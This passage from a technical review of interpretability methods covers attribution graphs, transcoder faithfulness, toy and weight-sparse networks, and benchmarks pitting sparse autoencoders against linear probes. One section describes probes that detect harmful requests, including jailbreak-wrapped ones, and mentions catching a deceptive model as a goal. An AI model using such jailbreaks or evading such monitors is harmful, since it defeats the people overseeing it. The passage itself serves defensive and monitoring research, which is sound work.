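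The finished diagram, called an attribution graph, has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs and the error terms. Error nodes send arrows to other nodes but receive none, so researchers can't trace back through them to earlier causes. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. This is a serious limitation for auditors, who often study unusual prompts.

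Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from something other than errors, so a node gets partial credit if only some of its input comes from errors. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and the per-layer version 0.37, but their completeness scores were almost the same, 0.80 and 0.78.

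*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best design had an average completeness score of 0.902 and an average replacement score of 0.617, which means that about 38% of the influence on the output began at error nodes.

### Frozen attention and normalisation

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Without this step, the effect would depend on what else was active, so an arrow between two features would have no single value.

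A graph with frozen attention shows which information moved between positions but not why the attention heads attended to those positions. One test prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and a later sentence ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", probably with induction heads. The attribution graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show how these heads matched the two occurrences of "Aunt".

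The omission of attention matters more in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph connects the model's answer, B, to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers later found three features that respond to correct options, and interventions showed that these features were important. They say that missing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, that later work tries to fill this gap with SAEs for attention or the residual stream.

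Normalisation rescales the residual stream before it enters a layer, roughly by dividing it by its length. If the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the layer receives (0.6, 0.8). If an intervention doubles the first number, the length becomes about 7.2 and the layer should receive (0.83, 0.55). If the length is frozen at 5, as circuit tracing does, the layer receives (1.2, 0.8). The first number is too large, and the second stays the same when it should fall. The frozen model can therefore get the size of an effect wrong even if its features are right.

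### Calculating an edge

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, the value of an arrow, or edge, from source feature s to target feature t is

edge = a_s × w

w = sum over layers ℓ of d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The source has strength a_s and writes in the direction d_(s,ℓ) at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry information from layer ℓ to the target. The sum covers every layer from the source's own to the last one before the target. All the edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature is active if that input exceeds its threshold.

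Suppose a target has two sources with strengths 2 and 3, and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2. Its input is

2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.2) = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4.

If the first source doubles to 4, the graph predicts 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 for the target. A researcher can test this by adding the first source's extra contribution to the original model's MLP outputs and measuring the target again. If attention is free to change and the result is 0.9, some response missing from the graph has cancelled half of the expected increase.

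How much the test reveals depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also froze attention in the original model, which "nearly forced" the direct effects to agree with the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. The indirect effects are a better test. If the target feeds a third feature with a weight of 0.5 and rises by 1.0, then according to the graph the third feature's input should rise by 0.5. In the original model, the effect has to pass through an actual MLP, which may respond differently from the transcoder.

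The graph also shows only active features, but a feature can matter because something has switched it off. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and the names of familiar people suppress them. An explanation of why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include what switched these features off. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This worked because they already had a hypothesis to test, whereas the main attraction of attribution graphs is that people can explore them without one.

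### Pruning the graph until people can read it

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm estimates how much each node influences the output and removes those that contribute least. It first ignores the signs of the edges and rescales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. In the example above, inputs of 1.0 and −0.6 become 62.5% and 37.5%. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

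B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth as many nodes and one five-hundredth as many edges, while the completeness score falls by about 20%. For a prompt about the acronym of a fictional security group, the trade-off looked like this:

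| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

These are calculations on the graph, so they don't show how the model would behave if it had only the remaining features. Ignoring signs also means that two inputs of +5 and −5 each receive half the influence, although their effects on the target cancel.

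The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers pick out the parts they find interesting and group similar features by hand. They group features partly because individual features can be too specific. For example, Haiku completed twelve test prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a mathematics problem.

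Earlier work with SAE features gives an idea of how low such a score can be. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how the small model Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. To score a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything averaged) / (full model's score − score with everything averaged)

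where the score is how strongly the model prefers the correct verb form. They examined one circuit closely, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete" and not with "managers". To keep the number of nodes manageable, they set a high threshold for including one. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. If the full model's preference were 5 and the average baseline 0, this circuit alone would reach only 1.05.

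Marks and colleagues could still understand the procedure this circuit follows, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and others carry that information past the clause between the subject and the verb. They also report that removing only a few nodes from their circuits eliminated the model's performance on a task. A circuit can therefore contain parts that the model needs and still be far from sufficient for the task. Some of the nodes were SAE errors that nobody could interpret, and removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model.

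### Testing graphs against the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing groups of features in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit of the answer and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the approximate size stayed much the same, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9+9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

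These tests support the broad division into paths, but they are easy to pass. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed too little. In another graph, reversing one group had only a minor effect on the output, and they needed a change five times as large to see a clear effect.

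A more systematic test removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the change in later features. The graphs' influence scores for pairs of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But influence has no sign, so the test used only the size of each change. A graph could do well even if it was wrong about whether one feature excites or suppresses another.

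The most direct test of mechanistic faithfulness was to apply the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size have this error if their directions differ by 37 degrees, since 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The local model was reasonably good at predicting immediate effects, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Attention was frozen in both models, so these figures don't include any error from attention patterns that would otherwise have changed.

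Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better and agreed with the original model's next token more often, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of later effects and much worse at predicting their size. A researcher who chose a transcoder by reconstruction or behavioural fidelity could therefore have ended up with a less faithful account of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation explains the errors in size.

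*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that many transcoder features closely copy a single neuron, and that these features account for over half of feature activations in the late layers of several models. They match the MLP's response to small changes much better than other features do, and they tend to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder. Checking which features copy neurons could help a researcher decide which parts of a late-layer graph to rely on.

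### Replications

Hanna and colleagues reproduced the Dallas example on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and a similar prompt about Oakland produced features for California. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their usual strength. The most likely answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. So the example isn't peculiar to Anthropic's models, although the replication is only partly independent because two of its authors also worked on the original study. Such a strong intervention shows that these features can control the answer, but it is little help in judging whether the graph's weights are right.

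*CLT-Forge* (2026), another open-source implementation, trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The transcoders explained about 70–80% of the variance in MLP outputs, with a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. These results confirm that other people can build the tool and get similar fidelity scores, but they don't confirm that the graphs represent the right mechanisms.

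Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closer to testing that, because part of the mechanism was already known. When GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", it gives higher probability to years after 1711. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien traced this to neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's transcoder matched the model's next token 59% of the time with 79 active features per token, similar to Anthropic's results.

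The graph contained relevant features, and Goodfire found them without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. But the features gave a messier picture than the neurons had. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11, like an entry in a lookup table. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

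Goodfire chose these features from a graph for one prompt, while the earlier study combined results from many. Using more prompts might have removed some of the irrelevant features and produced a circuit closer to the known one. A feature's measured effect on the output also sometimes didn't match the role suggested by the examples that activated it, and Goodfire could only guess why. Without the earlier study for comparison, a researcher could easily have concluded that the feature for 11 was part of a general rule for comparing numbers.

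## Experiments on networks whose mechanism can be checked

Goodfire could tell that its graph was misleading in places because earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 Small compares years. Researchers understand few mechanisms in language models that well, so they also test their methods on networks that they have written by hand, trained to be simple or left untrained, where they know at least part of the right answer.

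### A transcoder that memorises what the layer does not

Olah's toy model of August 2025 starts with a layer that computes the absolute value of every number in its input, using two neurons per number:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly these neurons as its features. Olah then added many copies of one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that fires on p and outputs p, and its features for the first three numbers shifted and stopped firing on p. The layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the layer hadn't.

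The two mechanisms give the same output on p but different outputs near it. Suppose the memorised feature outputs p at strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and no other feature is active. On p, its strength is 1, so its output is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the layer outputs 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers, but the transcoder outputs 0.9 for all three.

The memorised feature lowers the sparsity penalty. Without that feature, the transcoder needs three features at strength 1 to handle p. Under the tanh penalty from circuit tracing, with the constants set to 1, their total penalty is 3 × 0.76 = 2.28. The memorised feature's output has length √3 ≈ 1.73, so its penalty is only 0.94. This reduction justifies using a feature for p only if p is common enough. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of how often p appeared and how strongly training penalised active features.

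Matching the Jacobian exposes the difference. For the first three numbers at p, the two tables of derivatives are

layer: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

memorised feature: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

The squared difference is 6, even though the output error is zero. Comparing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of computation in a large layer, so Olah multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average. With this penalty added to the loss, the memorised feature disappeared, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off.

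A transcoder can also lower the new penalty without becoming more faithful, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah reports that the tanh penalty reduces this problem. The clutter from superposition is harder to deal with. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, he expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that concept and nine small ones that a transcoder shouldn't copy. He presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

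### Two steps turned into one

An ordinary transcoder has to get every layer's output right from that layer's own input, which limits how far its mechanism can drift from the network's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because its features can write to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem on a hand-built network that computes

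(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1. The network has two MLP layers:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. The answer i is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly with no active features in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features activated on the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Four others activated on inputs in which a pair matched. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did recover the second step.

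On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are both 1, so i is 1. If a researcher erases e before the second layer, the network's output drops to 0. The cross-layer transcoder still outputs 1, because it computes its output directly from the original inputs.

Once a feature is active, letting it write to another layer adds very little to the sparsity penalty. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a total length of 3, while nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. Designs that only limit the number of active features don't penalize the extra outputs.

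The researchers looked for the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the answer came from the first two layers. The Gemma comparison is weaker because the transcoders came from different groups and may also have differed for other reasons.

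They also studied how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. In new prompts, these features fired on 11 of 20 such lists and on none of 20 controls, and steering against them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features and made the completion look purely memorised. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so some of the structure in the per-layer graph might be an artefact of the transcoder. But the steering worked on the original model and on a made-up licence, which suggests that Gemma uses something more general than memory here.

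One proposed remedy is to penalise a feature's output to each layer separately. The researchers had not tested it, and a reader who tried it on Qwen 3 models saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers.

Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on values other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still work differently. Which view is right depends on the question, since this difference matters for finding out whether a model carries out the intermediate steps but not for predicting its answer.

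### Networks trained to have few connections

Leo Gao's case for full understanding relied partly on models that his team at OpenAI had trained to be simple. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, which sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to follow.

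They tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or roughly an 86% probability on the right answer, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

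One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. A neuron in the first MLP detects either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, for example, two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and the circuit correctly classifies the list as nested. The same two brackets in twenty tokens give 0.1, and the circuit wrongly classifies the list as flat. This mechanism implies that the full model should fail on longer lists, and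 it did when the researchers tested it. The result is good evidence of mechanistic faithfulness because the circuit had not been fitted to those inputs.

A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again mostly had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable. But four tests suggested that they misrepresented the models:

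- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task in which "is" has to follow a male name and "when" a female one. It needed about 30 nodes to get more than 95% right, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".
- In the full model, an attention head attends strongly to the name. In one pruned circuit the same head attends to every token equally, and the circuit works only because the nodes it kept are nearly silent on everything except names.
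- Some nodes change their roles. One is positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.
- Circuits generalise differently from the model. For prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", pruning used only pairs of names with opposite genders. Many runs produced circuits that almost always failed when the genders matched, although the full model gets 81% of those prompts right.

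A circuit that picks the opposite of the second name's gender would be right on all the pruning data but wrong whenever the two names have the same gender. Task loss and circuit size don't distinguish it from a circuit that uses the first name's gender.

The replication replaced the values of removed nodes with zero instead of their averages. This made circuits smaller, but the researcher later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Pruned circuits could also benefit from normalisation, because removing nodes shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation then magnifies the small contribution that is left. Freezing the normalisation led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. These results count against the pruning method more than against training sparse models. They also don't undermine the bracket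 circuit, which passed the kind of test that the pronoun circuits failed.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They remove one weight and have a language model write a short program that predicts where in ordinary text the removal matters. The program doesn't describe what the weight does. They then restore the weight only in the predicted places. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010 and the partial restoration reduces that increase to 0.002, the program has recovered 80% of the effect. Restoring the weight only in the other places should recover very little. On text that the language model had not seen, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models reliably passed this test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

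### Dictionaries compared with known features and random ones

Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on artificial activations built from known directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true in language models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200.

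The true features of real activations are unknown, so the same researchers compared ordinary trained SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. In the best-performing handicapped version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing facts in the model, compared with 0.72.

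That restriction still leaves a lot of room for learning. If r is the random starting direction and m is a meaningful one at right angles to it, the restriction allows the direction 0.8r + 0.6m, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with m. Keeping directions completely fixed lowered performance more. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score in another fell from just above 0.7 to about 0.6. But even with fixed directions, the best single feature for detecting a concept was about as accurate as before. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

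Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions of the SAEs' features predicted their activations about as well as descriptions of features from the trained network did. When the researchers kept the trained network but replaced each token's input with fresh noise, the prediction score fell almost to chance.

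A random network still passes on which token it received, so a feature for a single word may describe the network accurately. The score therefore can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that the variety of tokens that activate a feature better distinguished trained networks from random ones. This variety increased in later layers of trained networks, while most features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

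In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a test that uses real language but still has known units. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active could contribute at any token. The model's neurons were much easier to describe than those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for the dense model and 0.5 for guessing.

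Each MLP output is then a sum of eight known vectors, exactly as an SAE assumes. An SAE trained on these outputs had an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest SAE feature was 0.47. For a transcoder, the similarity was 0.71 and the error was 1%. An SAE is trained only on the outputs, and different sets of vectors can add up to the same outputs. A transcoder also has to predict from the layer's input when each vector is needed, which rules out some of the wrong sets. So although transcoders can misrepresent a computation, they may be the better way to find a layer's units. The ranking held when the researchers changed how many features could be active and how the methods chose them.

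They also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse MLPs. Each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons, and one responded to unrelated things such as body parts and expressions of time. Superposition predicts this mixing, which Cammarata didn't find when he shrank an image model. But because the dense MLP learned only to copy a sparse one, the experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons without showing that ordinary training does.

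### Dividing up the weights

SAEs and transcoders are new networks, so their parts need not correspond to anything in the original weights. Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads the activation along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

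A separate network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token, and the training loss favours as few as possible. The model should give nearly the same output when any combination of the other pieces is wholly or partly removed. This is stricter than requiring the same output only when they are all removed at once. Suppose two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same number. A pruning algorithm could discard both, because removing them together changes nothing. But removing just one changes the output, so parameter decomposition has to count both as needed. Training tries some combinations at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

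The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed 205 of them at a typical token. Randomly reducing the others raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When they instead searched for the most damaging combination of reductions, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160, which means the predictions had collapsed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable. An unlimited search might break even a faithful description by adding up many tiny interferences.

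When each method was trained with its usual objective, the decomposition preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. Matching the objectives removed this advantage, although the transcoders depended more on being tested on the objective they were trained for.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that without a demand for simplicity they could declare the whole model to be one component, which would trivially add up to the original weights. Restricting each piece to one reading direction and one writing direction helps, but such a piece can still combine two unrelated mechanisms. They therefore add a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a piece is needed. Before averaging, a piece needed at n tokens adds n × log₂(1 + n) to the penalty. One piece needed at 8 tokens adds 25.4, while two pieces needed at 4 tokens each add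 18.6 together, so training favours splitting the piece.

A reader of an earlier version of the method objected that when a matrix applies the same linear operation to many overlapping concepts, the method recovers the operation as a single piece instead of one piece per concept. One of the developers replied that this is the right answer when the network treats all the concepts alike, and that the method does split the matrix when later non-linear steps treat them differently.

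Suppose a matrix multiplies every activation by 5, and three concepts lie along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). No edit to the matrix can change its effect on the third concept alone, because any matrix that still multiplies the first two by 5 also multiplies every combination of them by 5. A transcoder could nevertheless have a separate feature for each concept. These features would help identify which concepts are present, but they would mislead someone who wants to edit the weights.

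The other obstacle is the amount of computation that a full decomposition takes. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts that handle chosen inputs and leave everything else in one large catch-all component. They extracted the parts of a four-block model that handle CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7% of the computation used for the published full decomposition. In a twelve-block model, they removed and rewrote memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. Because the method deliberately leaves the catch-all undivided, an auditor can't use it to find out what else the network contains.

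### From small networks to large ones

The failures in toy networks show what can happen, but not how often it happens in a language model. The Boolean network has only four binary inputs, so a full lookup table needs just 16 entries. With 30 inputs, it would need more than a billion. The penalty would still favour shortcuts, but a complete one might no longer be practical. Olah's memorised feature is wrong only because the layer has not memorised the repeated input. A language model may well memorise a text that appears thousands of times in its training data, and then a feature for that text would be correct.

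Successes in small networks don't always carry over to larger ones. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between the scores of trained and random models in small Pythia models, but it narrowed as the models grew.

Results from networks trained to be sparse may not apply to networks made sparse in another way. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image models, which takes much less compute than training sparse models from the start. The circuits in the pruned models contained far fewer weights, but only because the models had fewer weights in total. The circuits' share of the models' weights was at least as large as before pruning.

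Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. The researchers had not managed to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study existing dense models, they train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with maps that translate between their activations, but the results with this approach are preliminary.

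Their bracket circuit provides some direct evidence that a finding can transfer from a sparse model to dense ones. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which nobody had trained to be interpretable. But the dense models were also small, and the circuit predicted only one kind of error.

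## Tests on set tasks against simpler methods

Researchers can use a network with a known mechanism to check whether a description is right. To check whether the description helps anyone do a job better than a simpler method would, they need a task with an objective score and a baseline. Several groups ran such tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in 2025, and the SAEs mostly did worse than the baselines.

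### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful requests. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with goals like catching a deceptive model, SAEs should already make something possible that other methods don't.

The task was to use the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a user was asking for something harmful. Some harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, which are text added to trick the model into complying. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as the number of words in it. The researchers trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that the training data didn't contain.

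They expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the main concepts, which are more likely to carry over.

The opposite happened. The score, called AUROC or AUC, is the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it did very well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

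Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered AUROC by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A drop of 0.048, for example from 0.999 to 0.951, means ranking 49 pairs in 1,000 wrongly instead of one. The SAE's reconstruction error therefore did make the probes worse in practice, but a test on familiar prompts would have shown almost none of this loss.

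The researchers weren't sure why the SAEs did worse. The model may not build "harmful intent" out of a few simple concepts, or the SAE may have missed or distorted the relevant ones. Accidental patterns may also have their own features, in which case making a probe sparse wouldn't necessarily keep it from using them. The researchers came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should do better on this test. But they still counted the result against SAEs, because people want to detect harmful intent and a linear probe does it with little compute. This result and similar ones from other groups led them to put less work into SAEs.

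### Probing on 113 data sets

Because a single task might suit SAEs badly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks included judging whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers used activations from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their baselines were logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and four other common classifiers.

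Kantamneni and Engels asked how much SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and reported its score on separate test data, first with only the baselines to choose from and then with SAE probes added. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The SAE probe is chosen, and the reported score falls by 0.02. A researcher who chose methods by test score would never see such a loss, and Kantamneni and Engels say that some of their own early successes disappeared when they stopped choosing that way.

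With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tested four conditions in which they thought readable features might help: as few as two training examples, very unequal classes, up to half of the labels flipped at random, and test data of a different kind from the training data. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of them.

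A good label can still leave out a feature's limitations. One feature that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

The choice of baseline also mattered. Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their data sets, and the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline could use only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share dropped to 8.7%.

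A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post by Kantamneni and Engels, argued that even an ideal SAE might do worse than simpler methods. All the probes used the same layer, where the model might not represent the relevant concept, and some tasks may depend on many small concepts at once. Suppose the ideal direction for a probe is the sum of 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. The best direction made from 16 of them has a cosine similarity of only 16/(10 × 4) = 0.4 with it, so a 16-feature probe could do badly even if every feature were correct. The study also used probes with 128 features, which would be enough for this example but not for a more complicated one. So these results are much better evidence about whether to use SAEs for classification than about whether SAEs find the model's concepts.

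### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering as well as detection. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The test passages included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

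A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so high ratings on two criteria don't make up for a 0 on the third. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, but 0, 2 and 2 give 0. A model that mentions the concept in every answer but ignores the instruction therefore scores badly.

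| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

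LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with a concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering.

The SAEs' poor detection score comes largely from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing 90% of the gap to the best method. They acknowledge that the automatically written labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, since a classifier that only counted words, without using the model, scored 0.914.

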